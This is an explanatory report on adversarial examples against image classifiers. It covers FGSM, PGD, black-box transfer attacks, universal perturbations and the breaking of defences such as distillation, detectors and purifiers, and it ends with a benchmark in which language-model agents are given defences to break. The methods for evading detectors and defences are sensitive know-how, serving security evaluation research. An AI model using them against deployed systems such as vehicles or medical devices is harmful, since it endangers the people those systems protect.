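# Adversarial examples and why they persist in autonomous vehicles and medical devices

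## What an adversarial example is, and how the first ones were found (2013 to 2017)

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually only slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph. The original and the altered copy look the same to a person, but an image classifier that labels the original correctly gives the copy a different label, often with high confidence. In 2013, researchers first reported this in deep neural networks, the layered models behind most modern image recognition. These networks now detect pedestrians and road signs for automated cars and flag suspicious areas in medical scans, where a wrong output can injure someone.

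### What the attacker changes, and by how much

An image classifier is a function from pixels to class scores. Its input is a list of numbers giving the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three numbers each, or 3,072 numbers in total. Each number is between 0 and 255, though researchers often rescale them to run from 0 to 1. The classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. It computes these scores using weights, which are numbers adjusted during training.

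Training measures error with the loss, a number that is low when the correct class has a high score and high when another class scores higher. At each step, the training software computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how quickly and in which direction the loss changes as each weight changes, and then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. An attacker can use the same calculation to hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and change the pixels to increase the loss.

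Most papers measure the size of a change with one of two norms. The L∞ norm is the largest amount by which any single number in the image changes. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make under the chosen norm. A very common L∞ budget is 8/255, which lets all 3,072 colour values move at once, each going up or down by at most 8 of the 255 steps between dark and fully bright, or about 3% of the range. If they all move by the full amount, the L2 norm of the change is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) kept most of its experiments to 16 steps or fewer, because people perceive changes of that size as slight noise, if at all.

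A budget is one part of a threat model. The full model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, set out the usual options. The attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one (a targeted attack). In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the internals and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered input on a different model that they can access, then uses it against the target.

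Norm budgets model real attackers crudely, because an attacker has no particular reason to keep changes too small to see. Carlini and colleagues concede this and call the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited". They defend it on the grounds that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones too. A bad result under an L∞ budget is therefore strong evidence that stickers on a stop sign could fool the model, but a good result is only weak evidence that they couldn't, since a model that resists small changes may still fail against less restricted ones.

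Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the percentage it still gets right under the strongest attacks tried within the budget. Finding the worst allowed change to an image is usually intractable, so testers approximate it with the attacks they have. A better attack can only lower the figure, so robust accuracy is an upper bound on the model's true robustness.

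Adversarial examples are used to attack a finished model. Tampering with the training data, which researchers call poisoning, is a different problem that this report does not cover.

### Spam filters and PDF files

People had been fooling simpler classifiers for about a decade before anyone tried it on deep networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied spam filters. These filters were linear, meaning they gave each word a weight, added up the weights, and marked a message as spam if the total was high. A spammer could get a message through by changing the few words with the largest weights, while keeping it readable.

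Researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers, whose output is not a plain weighted sum, would be harder to evade. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov seemed to confirm this. Their most aggressive evasion strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector, which they attributed to the detector's complicated internal transformation. Biggio and Roli consider this a mistake, because the attack was good enough for linear classifiers but had not been designed to evade nonlinear ones.

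The better-aimed attack came the same year, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, reposted in 2017), by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov. They started from the observation that an attacker can use the gradient to find which features to change, however complex the classifier is, as long as its output varies smoothly enough to have a gradient. They framed the attack as the optimisation problem of finding the point x that minimises the classifier's maliciousness score g(x) while staying within a maximum distance of the original sample. The procedure takes small steps down the gradient and, whenever a step leaves the permitted region, moves the point back to the edge of that region. Nearly all later attacks on deep networks have the same basic structure.

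They first tried it on handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection of grey images of 28 × 28 pixels, and altered a "3" so that a linear classifier classified it as a "7". They limited the total change in brightness to 5,000 grey levels, an average of about 6 out of 255 per pixel. To a person, the altered digit only weakly resembled a 7.

The realistic test used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The detectors counted how often about 100 structural keywords occurred in a file. An attacker can freely add objects to a PDF but cannot easily delete them without breaking the file, so the attack could only raise the counts. Against a linear support vector machine (a standard classifier of the time) with the alarm threshold set at 0.5% false positives, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade detection. The success rate was only slightly lower when the attacker did not know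 the detector and had to train a substitute on 100 files.

Neural networks at first looked much more robust in this test because the search stalled. Far from the decision boundary, their output was nearly flat, so the gradient was close to zero. Once Biggio and colleagues added a second term that pushed the file to resemble known harmless ones, the search could continue and the networks became far easier to evade. Evaluations of many later defences also mistook a stalled attack for a robust model.

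### The discovery in deep networks

According to Biggio and Roli, the group that found the effect in deep networks was trying to interpret what image networks had learned, not studying attackers. Its members looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter its label. They expected the background or the structure of the object to change substantially, but the altered picture looked like the original.

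Adversarial examples were surprising because researchers had assumed, almost always without saying so, that a network would behave well on images very close to its training images. Theorists of deep learning had argued that many nonlinear layers let a network generalise much further, for instance to the same object seen from another viewpoint, where the pixels are quite different. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) describes the assumption as a kind of smoothness, meaning that all images within a small enough radius of a given image should get the same label, since imperceptible changes do not normally turn one object into another. The paper's main result was that deep networks do not have this property.

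They posed the search as follows. Given an image x and a wrong label l, find the change r with the smallest L2 norm such that

f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1,

where f is the classifier. The exact problem is hard. As an approximation they minimised a sum of two terms, the size of r multiplied by a constant c and the loss for the wrong label l, using a general-purpose optimisation routine (L-BFGS) and searching over c for a solution that produced the label l.

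The researchers tested small digit classifiers for MNIST, a network of about a billion parameters that had learned without labels from some 10 million YouTube images, and AlexNet, whose results on the large photograph collection ImageNet had made deep learning famous. For every network and every sample they studied, the search found an adversarial example very close to the original. On AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 randomly chosen images was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is less than 2 of the 255 brightness steps. In the published AlexNet examples, the network labelled every altered image an ostrich.

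Random noise is far less effective than deliberate changes at fooling a network. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, until people could hardly read them, and a network still labelled 51% correctly. Deliberate changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero, so the direction of a change evidently mattered far more than its size.

The finding that drew most attention was that the same altered image often fools a second network. To check that this wasn't just because both networks had learned the same accidents of the same data, the researchers split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. The perturbations still transferred, but only partially, and they needed to be somewhat larger. Minimal perturbations computed for a network trained on the first half caused an error rate of only 5.9% on a network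 of the same design trained on the second half, compared with 2.4% for random noise of equal size. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations from 0.06 to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size caused only 2.7%. Enlarged perturbations computed for the second network caused a 27% error rate on the first.

Szegedy and colleagues had no settled explanation. They suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare yet lie close to almost every image, much as the rational numbers are scattered among the reals. They also calculated upper bounds on how much each layer of AlexNet could amplify a small change in its input. The bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11 per layer, and their product over the eight layers is nearly 800,000, so a tiny change to the input could in principle produce a very large change in the output. They noted that large bounds do not prove that adversarial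 examples exist, though small enough bounds would rule them out.

### The linear explanation

In those results, plain linear classifiers on MNIST were about as easy to fool as the deep networks. The least regularised linear classifier needed an average distortion of 0.062, and the sigmoid networks needed 0.058 and 0.065. This was hard to reconcile with the idea of pockets in a highly nonlinear function. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) built on this finding in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, arguing that the networks were vulnerable because they were too linear.

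The argument takes a few lines. A linear model multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the products to get a score, w·x. If an attacker adds a perturbation η, the score becomes

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

Suppose that no element of η may exceed ε in size. The attacker then does the most damage by moving every input by the full ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, so that every product in the sum w·η is positive. With η = ε·sign(w), the score shifts by

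w·η = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × m × n,

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute weight. The L∞ size of the perturbation is ε whatever n is, while its effect on the score grows with n.

For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, a deliberate perturbation can shift a linear model's output by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.96. Each input contributes only about 0.0003 on average, but all the contributions have the same sign. If the signs are random, as in noise, most of the contributions cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical shift is then 0.0314 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017, which is some 55 times smaller. This accounts for the gap between the effects of noise and deliberate perturbation. It also suggests why training on noisy images barely helped Goodfellow and colleagues, who still measured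 error rates of 86% to 90% under attack.

In practice, vulnerability grows more slowly than n, because the usual ways of initialising a network give it smaller weights when it has more inputs. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard architectures before training, vulnerability grows with the square root of the number of inputs. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many inputs as a CIFAR-10 image, so by this result the vulnerability is about 7 times as great.

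Deep networks are not linear, but their designers make them nearly so on purpose, since such networks are easier to train. If the loss is roughly linear around an image, its gradient with respect to the pixels plays the part of w, and the best perturbation within the budget follows directly:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

where L is the loss, y the correct label and ∇ₓL the gradient with respect to the pixels. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It takes one gradient calculation, where the search of 2013 needed a whole optimisation per image.

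The attack worked well enough to make the theory attractive. It raised the error rate of a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. With ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, which changes an MNIST digit a lot but leaves it legible, a multi-layer network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On ImageNet, Goodfellow and colleagues changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph with a perturbation the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

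The linear account also offered an explanation for transfer. If each network resembles a linear classifier fit to the same task, different networks have similar weights, and a perturbation that lines up with one set of weights also lines up with the others. When a deep network and a simple linear one both erred on the same attacked digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that the linear account left some of the transferred mistakes unexplained.

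Later papers challenged the linear explanation. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) constructs image classes on which linear models do not suffer from adversarial examples, so linearity in many dimensions cannot be sufficient by itself. It proposes a geometric explanation instead. Real images occupy a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. A class boundary that runs close to the sheet, tilted towards it, can separate the training data perfectly and still be crossed by a short step off the sheet. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the assumption of local linearity. Many networks are piecewise linear, and the paper examines the linear pieces between an image and its FGSM version. There were many pieces, packed more densely in the attack direction than in random ones, which contradicts the assumption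 as Goodfellow and colleagues had stated it.

That result seems less damaging to the linear explanation than it sounds, because a path made of many short straight segments can still run nearly straight. Experiments in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* also showed a close one-to-one relation between the average size of a network's gradients and how easily it was fooled. Linearity looks like a good approximation over short distances, but it doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. Later explanations focus more on what networks learn from their data.

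### From one step to many

If the loss surface curves, a single long step in a straight line will overshoot or drift off course. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many short ones. Their iterative method moved each pixel value by one brightness step at a time, recomputed the gradient, and clipped any value that had strayed outside the budget. They compared the methods on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, using a network called Inception v3. The one-step attack roughly halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but a larger ε then brought little further gain up to about 32. An iterative version that steered each image towards the class the network considered least likely destroyed most correct classifications even at fairly small budgets. (The same paper includes the first tests on printed and photographed adversarial images, an early form of physical attack.)

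The version that became standard is projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it. For an L∞ budget it runs like this:

1. Pick a random starting point x₀ within ε of the original image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
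4. Project: bring any value that has moved more than ε from the original, or out of the valid brightness range, back to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. If computing time allows, restart from other random points and keep the result with the highest loss.

In symbols, one round is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ),

where Π stands for the projection. On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, with 7 steps during training and 20 for their hardest test. The name is slightly misleading, since the attack climbs the loss; it descends only on the negative of the loss. Biggio and Roli note with some justice that attacks with projected gradients were already in use against other classifiers.

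In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that produces an error, which is a good way to study how sensitive a network is. With PGD, the tester sets a limit on the size of the change and looks for the most harmful change within that limit, which is closer to what a real attacker would do.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst point in the budget, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The end points were far apart, but their loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they allowed that such attacks might miss isolated higher peaks.

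Their CIFAR-10 network shows how much the choice of attack matters. They had trained it on attacked images (adversarial training), which made it much harder to fool than an ordinary network.

| Attack on the same network, ε = 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
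| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

A tester who had run only the last of these would have reported a network that was almost immune.

### Attacks without access to the model

Ordinary systems were still vulnerable behind a web interface, even though attacks transferred weakly to one specially hardened network. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) showed how to attack a model when the attacker can only submit images and read the labels that come back. The attacker collects a small set of inputs, such as ten images of each digit, has the target label them, and trains a substitute network on the results. The attacker then uses the substitute's gradients to find the directions in which its output changes fastest, generates new inputs along those directions, and has the target label these too. After a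 few rounds of training, the substitute's decision boundaries approximate the target's, and the attacker computes adversarial examples on the substitute with full white-box knowledge.

They tested this on models that three commercial services had trained for them. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples, Amazon's 96.19% and Google's 88.94%. The design of the substitute model made relatively little difference. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) obtained the Amazon and Google figures with only 800 queries, and extended transfer attacks to more pairs of model types, including support vector machines and decision trees. Keeping a model's weights secret offers limited protection against these attacks.

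A single perturbation can work on many images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built one fixed pattern per network from 10,000 ImageNet pictures. They went through the pictures and, whenever the pattern failed to fool the network, added the smallest change that would make it succeed, then projected the result back to a budget of 10 brightness steps. When added to 50,000 pictures not used to build it, the pattern changed the predicted label on between 77.8% and 93.7% of them, depending on which of six networks was targeted. The pattern computed for one network, VGG-19, also changed more than half of the labels on each of the other five. An attacker can therefore compute a pattern in advance and has nothing to calculate at the moment of attack.

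Results like these suggest that there are directions in pixel space along which many networks misclassify many images, and they rule out the idea that adversarial examples generally lie in isolated pockets. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that the adversarial examples that transferred between two simple MNIST networks spanned a 25-dimensional space. The more dimensions such spaces have, the more likely it is that two models' spaces overlap.

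### A bug of early networks, or something lasting?

By 2017, researchers had found the effect in linear models, support vector machines and deep networks, and it persisted when the architecture or training data changed. Some obvious remedies had also failed. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an ensemble of twelve networks, its error rate was 91.1%. A model that had learned to represent the digits as well as classify them had an error rate of 97.5%.

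The same paper gave reasons to think the weakness could be fixed and reasons to think it might be permanent. A known theorem guarantees that a large enough network can represent practically any function, including one that stays constant around every image. Standard training does not require this, but it could be changed to do so. One family of models, radial basis function networks, already behaved better. They also gave wrong answers under attack, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%. However, Goodfellow and colleagues could not get deeper models of that sort to train well, and they suspected a general trade-off in which models that are easy to train are also easy to perturb. If so, the weakness came with the ease of training that had made deep learning practical.

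Mądry and colleagues wrote in 2017 that "secure neural networks are within reach", though their best CIFAR-10 network still failed on more than half of the attacked images. Less than two years later, Carlini and colleagues, including Mądry, Goodfellow and Kurakin, published a guide to testing defences. They wrote in its opening that most defences published until then had quickly turned out not to work.

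## Defences that were published and then broken (2015 to 2026)

Most defences against adversarial examples train the network to classify altered images correctly, add a detector that rejects altered images, or try to remove the perturbation before the network classifies the image. Researchers have broken defences of all three kinds. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Breaking a defence means reducing its accuracy well below the published figure while staying within the threat model its authors chose.

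### Defensive distillation

The first defence to attract wide attention came from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They adapted a technique for compressing large networks into small ones. A classifier turns its class scores, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function,

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

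where zᵢ is the logit for class i and T, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities. Defensive distillation trains a first network at a high temperature and records the probabilities it gives for each training image, for instance 80% for a 7 and 20% for a 1. A second network of the same design then learns from these probabilities, at the same temperature, and goes into use at T = 1. Papernot and colleagues expected this to produce a smoother function, whose output would change little when the pixels changed a little.

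Defensive distillation cut the success rate of an attack that alters a small number of pixels from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. It also shrank the network's gradients by a factor of up to 10³⁰, which seemed to explain the improvement. Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016) that the method also stopped the fast gradient sign attack (FGSM).

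The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that the tiny gradients were an artefact of how the logits were scaled. Training at T = 100 divides every logit by 100, so the network compensates by learning logits about 100 times larger. When T is set back to 1, these larger logits are no longer scaled down. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

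Suppose an ordinary network scores the correct class 5 points higher than another class. The other class then has a probability of about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, and a small change to the pixels alters that probability measurably. With a lead of 500, the probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer using 32-bit numbers stores as zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so an attack that follows it has no direction to move in, even though the network is still about as easy to fool as before.

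Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T again before computing the gradient. With this and two smaller changes, the attack made the distilled network assign the attacker's chosen wrong label to 96.4% of the digits, altering about 36 pixels on average. The modified attack succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network. The comparison slightly favours the ordinary network because they had tuned the attack on distilled ones, but it suggests that distillation provided little if any benefit.

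A month later they published a stronger attack, now usually called C&W after its authors. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, worked directly with the logits, which do not round to zero. For a target class t, the attack minimises the size of the change plus a constant times

max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ , −κ ).

The difference inside the brackets is positive until t has the highest logit, and κ sets how far ahead t should get before the attack stops increasing its lead. On distilled networks, the attack found an adversarial example for every image Carlini and Wagner tried. Distillation raised the average L2 change needed on CIFAR-10 from 0.33 to 0.60, but spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, a change of 0.60 is less than 3 of the 255 brightness steps per value. In the original MNIST tests, raising the temperature from 1 to 100 had cut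 the older attack's success rate from 91% to 0.5%, but raising it made no difference to how close the new attack's adversarial examples were to the original digits. FGSM still failed on distilled networks after the division by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

### Detectors

Some defences try to detect and reject altered images rather than classify them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors, proposed in seven papers over the previous year, and evaded them all.

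The simplest detector design adds an output class for adversarial examples to the classifier. On MNIST, one such network caught 98.5% of C&W examples made by an attacker who ignored the detector. An attacker who knows about the extra class can treat it as one more label to avoid. The attack then succeeded every time, and the average L2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. A detector that is a separate network is slightly harder to attack. Carlini and Wagner combined it with the classifier into a single function with one additional logit. That logit exceeds all the others whenever the detector would flag the input, so they could attack the function like any other classifier.

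Several of the detectors had seemed more effective than they were because their tests were weak. One that examined the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 network caught 99% of the examples produced by simple attacks. When the attacker used C&W, without trying to evade the detector, it caught 81% of the examples and wrongly rejected 28% of normal images.

Other detectors relied on statistical differences between natural and altered images. One used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the data. The last patterns contributed far more to altered MNIST digits than to natural ones. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to pixels at the edge of the image, which are nearly always exactly zero in natural digits. The attack had made some of them slightly positive. The difference did not appear on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST an attacker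 could avoid detection by leaving the contribution of the last patterns unchanged.

One detector measured how typical an image's internal representation was for its class. It did better on MNIST, where evading it took an average change of 3.81, large enough for people to start noticing. On CIFAR-10, however, 80% of the adversarial examples scored as more typical than the originals.

The randomised detector was harder to evade. It runs the network 30 times with different neurons switched off and rejects images on which the answers vary. It caught 95% of ordinary C&W examples on CIFAR-10, and it still caught 60% when Carlini and Wagner first adapted their attack to it. That result made the detector look stronger than it was, because the attack's loss function used probabilities instead of logits and so varied over too wide a range for the search to work. Carlini and Wagner then changed their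 approach and evaded this detector too.

### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, named this kind of failure "obfuscated gradients". The defence's design deprives the attacker of a useful gradient, but the adversarial examples still exist.

An example with a single pixel shows the effect. The pixel's brightness x runs from 0 to 1, and the defence rounds x to the nearest tenth before classification. The classifier computes the score 0.55 − v, where v is the rounded value, and outputs "stop sign" if the score is positive. At x = 0.53, v is 0.5 and the score is 0.05, so the output is "stop sign". The attacker may change x by up to 0.03.

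Between 0.45 and 0.55 the rounded value stays at 0.5, so small changes in x do not change the score. The gradient is therefore zero, and PGD, which follows the gradient in small steps, does not move. But x = 0.56, which is well within the budget, rounds to 0.6 and gives a score of −0.05, so the model no longer classifies the sign as a stop sign.

To find it, the attacker keeps the rounding when computing the output but replaces it with a smooth function when computing the gradient. Rounding changes x only slightly, so the natural replacement is the function that returns x itself, which has a slope of 1. The estimated gradient of the score is then −1, so the attacker increases x. A first step of 0.015 takes x to 0.545 and leaves the score unchanged. The estimated gradient is still −1, so the attacker takes a second step to 0.56, which succeeds. Athalye and colleagues call this method backward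 pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. An attacker can also avoid gradients by comparing the scores at two points further apart, such as 0.48 and 0.58, which gives the same slope of −1.

A flat or broken step like this one is a common cause of obfuscated gradients. Randomness is another, because a gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next. The attacker gets around this by averaging over many draws. Very long computations are a third cause, because the gradient can shrink to nothing or grow without limit. The attacker then has to reformulate the problem or use a stand-in for the computation.

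Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers all claimed resistance to white-box attacks but offered no proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The table lists the cases in which the authors' own figures are directly comparable.

| Defence | Test images | Accuracy its authors reported | Accuracy left |
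|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (brightness as a row of on/off values) | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Rebuilding the image from patches of clean images, and similar transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

In the thermometer paper's own tests, examples transferred from another model reduced the defended network's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. An attacker who knows the whole model can do anything an outsider can, so the white-box attack must have been failing. The new attack reduced accuracy to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Adding the encoding had made the network less robust, apparently because it had trained on examples from an attack that was too weak.

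The researchers who proposed random resizing as a defence had considered an attack over many more random choices, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried it out by averaging gradients over random draws, and obtained the label they wanted on every image.

The two remaining defences did not obfuscate gradients. One was adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues had proposed it, and their claims held. The other was a variant whose authors had tested it properly and so claimed much less, about 16% accuracy at half the usual perturbation budget.

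### Purifying the image first

PixelDefend is one of the defences that purify the input, moving it towards images the defender considers natural. It uses a generative model, which estimates how probable an image is, to search near each input for a more probable one. The PixelDefend paper had ruled out an attack on the whole system because the model runs so many times in succession that the gradient vanishes. The stand-in used against rounding also works here, because a good purifier returns an image very close to the one it received. Combining PixelDefend with adversarial training gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

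Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one that a trained generator network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images. If Defense-GAN worked perfectly, it would return these images unchanged and offer no protection against them. In practice, it was imprecise and altered them enough to spoil many of the attacks. The best attack succeeded on only 45% of MNIST digits, and the remaining 55% accuracy was partly due to Defense-GAN's errors.

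A later purifier, ME-Net, deletes a random share of the pixels and reconstructs them from the rest. Its original evaluation took account of the earlier breaks by using BPDA, but computed each gradient from a single random deletion. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) averaged over 40 deletions at every step. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 35% to 15%, and from 50% to 32% for a version with adversarial training. The same network design with adversarial training alone keeps over 40%.

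ME-Net's classifier seems to have gained a little real robustness from training on damaged and repaired images. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the purifier and attacked the classifier alone, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, though it had never trained on attacked images. The purifier itself did not add to this robustness.

### Thirteen defences that had tested themselves

An adaptive attack is one designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. Almost no defence papers included one in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether the newer defences were better, Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen, including ME-Net, from three leading conferences and broke every one using techniques that were already well known. All but one of the groups behind the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining group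 did not reply.

The following results are all for CIFAR-10. The budget was about 8/255, except for the diverse ensemble, where it was only 0.01.

| Defence | Idea | Reported | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | Each layer passes on only its largest values | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Many networks each give one bit of the answer | 57% | under 5% |
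| Diverse ensemble | Several networks trained to differ in their wrong answers | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | Average the answers over blends with other images | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | One specially trained detector per class | 55% | 37% |

The diverse ensemble appeared robust because its authors had not searched for adversarial examples for long enough, running PGD for only 10 steps. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy under attack from 48% to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three random starts per image. A different type of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and moves back towards the original, reduced it to zero.

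The defence based on error-correcting codes had a numerical flaw. Its program took a logarithm shortly after an exponential, two operations that cancel out on paper but made the gradients unstable. There was a clue in the published results, which showed nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. That budget allows an attacker to turn any picture into a uniform grey square, and no classifier can get 40% of identical grey squares right when there are ten classes. The same accuracy curve had been presented as evidence that the defence did not mask gradients.

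The k-winners-take-all defence deliberately obstructed gradient-based attacks. Tiny changes to the input switch different neurons on and off, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient is valid only in a minute region. The defence's designers assumed that attacks without gradients are always weaker, and relied mainly on transfer attacks as the alternative. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the abrupt changes by averaging over 20,000 random points around the image at each step of their attack.

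In other cases the attack optimised the wrong objective. The original test of mixup inference ran several attacks, each of which failed, and averaged the resulting images. It should have averaged the gradients within one attack. The 43.9% accuracy that remained was almost exactly what the underlying network achieved without the defence. The asymmetrical defence was the one that Tramèr and colleagues had expected to survive. The original attack on it was designed to raise the highest score of any wrong class, which it could do by raising every class's score equally, without changing the prediction. Targeting each wrong class in turn fixed the problem.

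Later detectors did no better than those from 2017. One rejected images whose logits changed too much under random noise. It caught 71.4% of attacks in its original evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues altered inputs until their logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class, including under noise. The detector caught none of these altered images. This approach should work against many tests computed from the logits, because the altered image has the same logits as a natural one.

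### What a sound evaluation requires

In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues explain how to test a defence convincingly. Researchers who propose a defence must state a threat model precise enough for an experiment to prove them wrong. They must also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, as cryptographers have done since the nineteenth century. They may keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, if they can easily replace it and nobody can work it out by querying the system. They must then attack the whole defence with methods designed specifically to break it, and publish the code and the trained model.

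Some inexpensive checks reveal whether an attack has stalled:

- Many small steps should do better than one large step.
- White-box attacks should do better than black-box attacks, and better than random noise.
- A larger budget should produce more errors, and a very large one should reduce accuracy to the level of guessing.
- Doubling the number of steps should make no difference.

Testers also need to combine their attacks image by image. If one attack fools the model on half of the test images and another fools it on the other half, each leaves 50% accuracy when reported separately, but an attacker who tries both on every image reduces accuracy to 0%.

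Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on the checklist alone, because a useless defence could pass every item, and adversarial training, one of the strongest defences known at the time, does not. They also advise against giving any weight to tests in which the attacker is unaware of the defence. The 2017 study of detectors included such tests only to show how weak some detectors were. Its authors regret not making this explicit and discourage others from citing the study to justify that threat model.

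These requirements were largely public by 2018, but capable researchers went on missing them, partly because the task is lopsided. As Athalye and colleagues put it, an attacker has to find one way through, while a defender has to show that there is none. An experiment can prove that an attack works, but it can only provide evidence that no attack exists. A failed attack also looks much the same whether the defence is strong or the attack has a bug, and researchers who have just worked hard on a defence have little reason to suspect a bug.

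Tramèr and colleagues suggest another cause. Papers that break defences usually describe the attack that worked but leave out the failed attempts and the reasoning, so readers copy the attack without learning how to design one. Checking someone else's defence is also slow. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as testing them, and few outsiders will do that for a defence without public code.

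### Handing the attack to AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needed its own attack. AutoAdvExBench tests how much of this work language models can now do. An agent receives a defence's paper and code and has to produce adversarial images that defeat the defence. Scoring is simple, since anyone can run the defended model on the images and count the errors.

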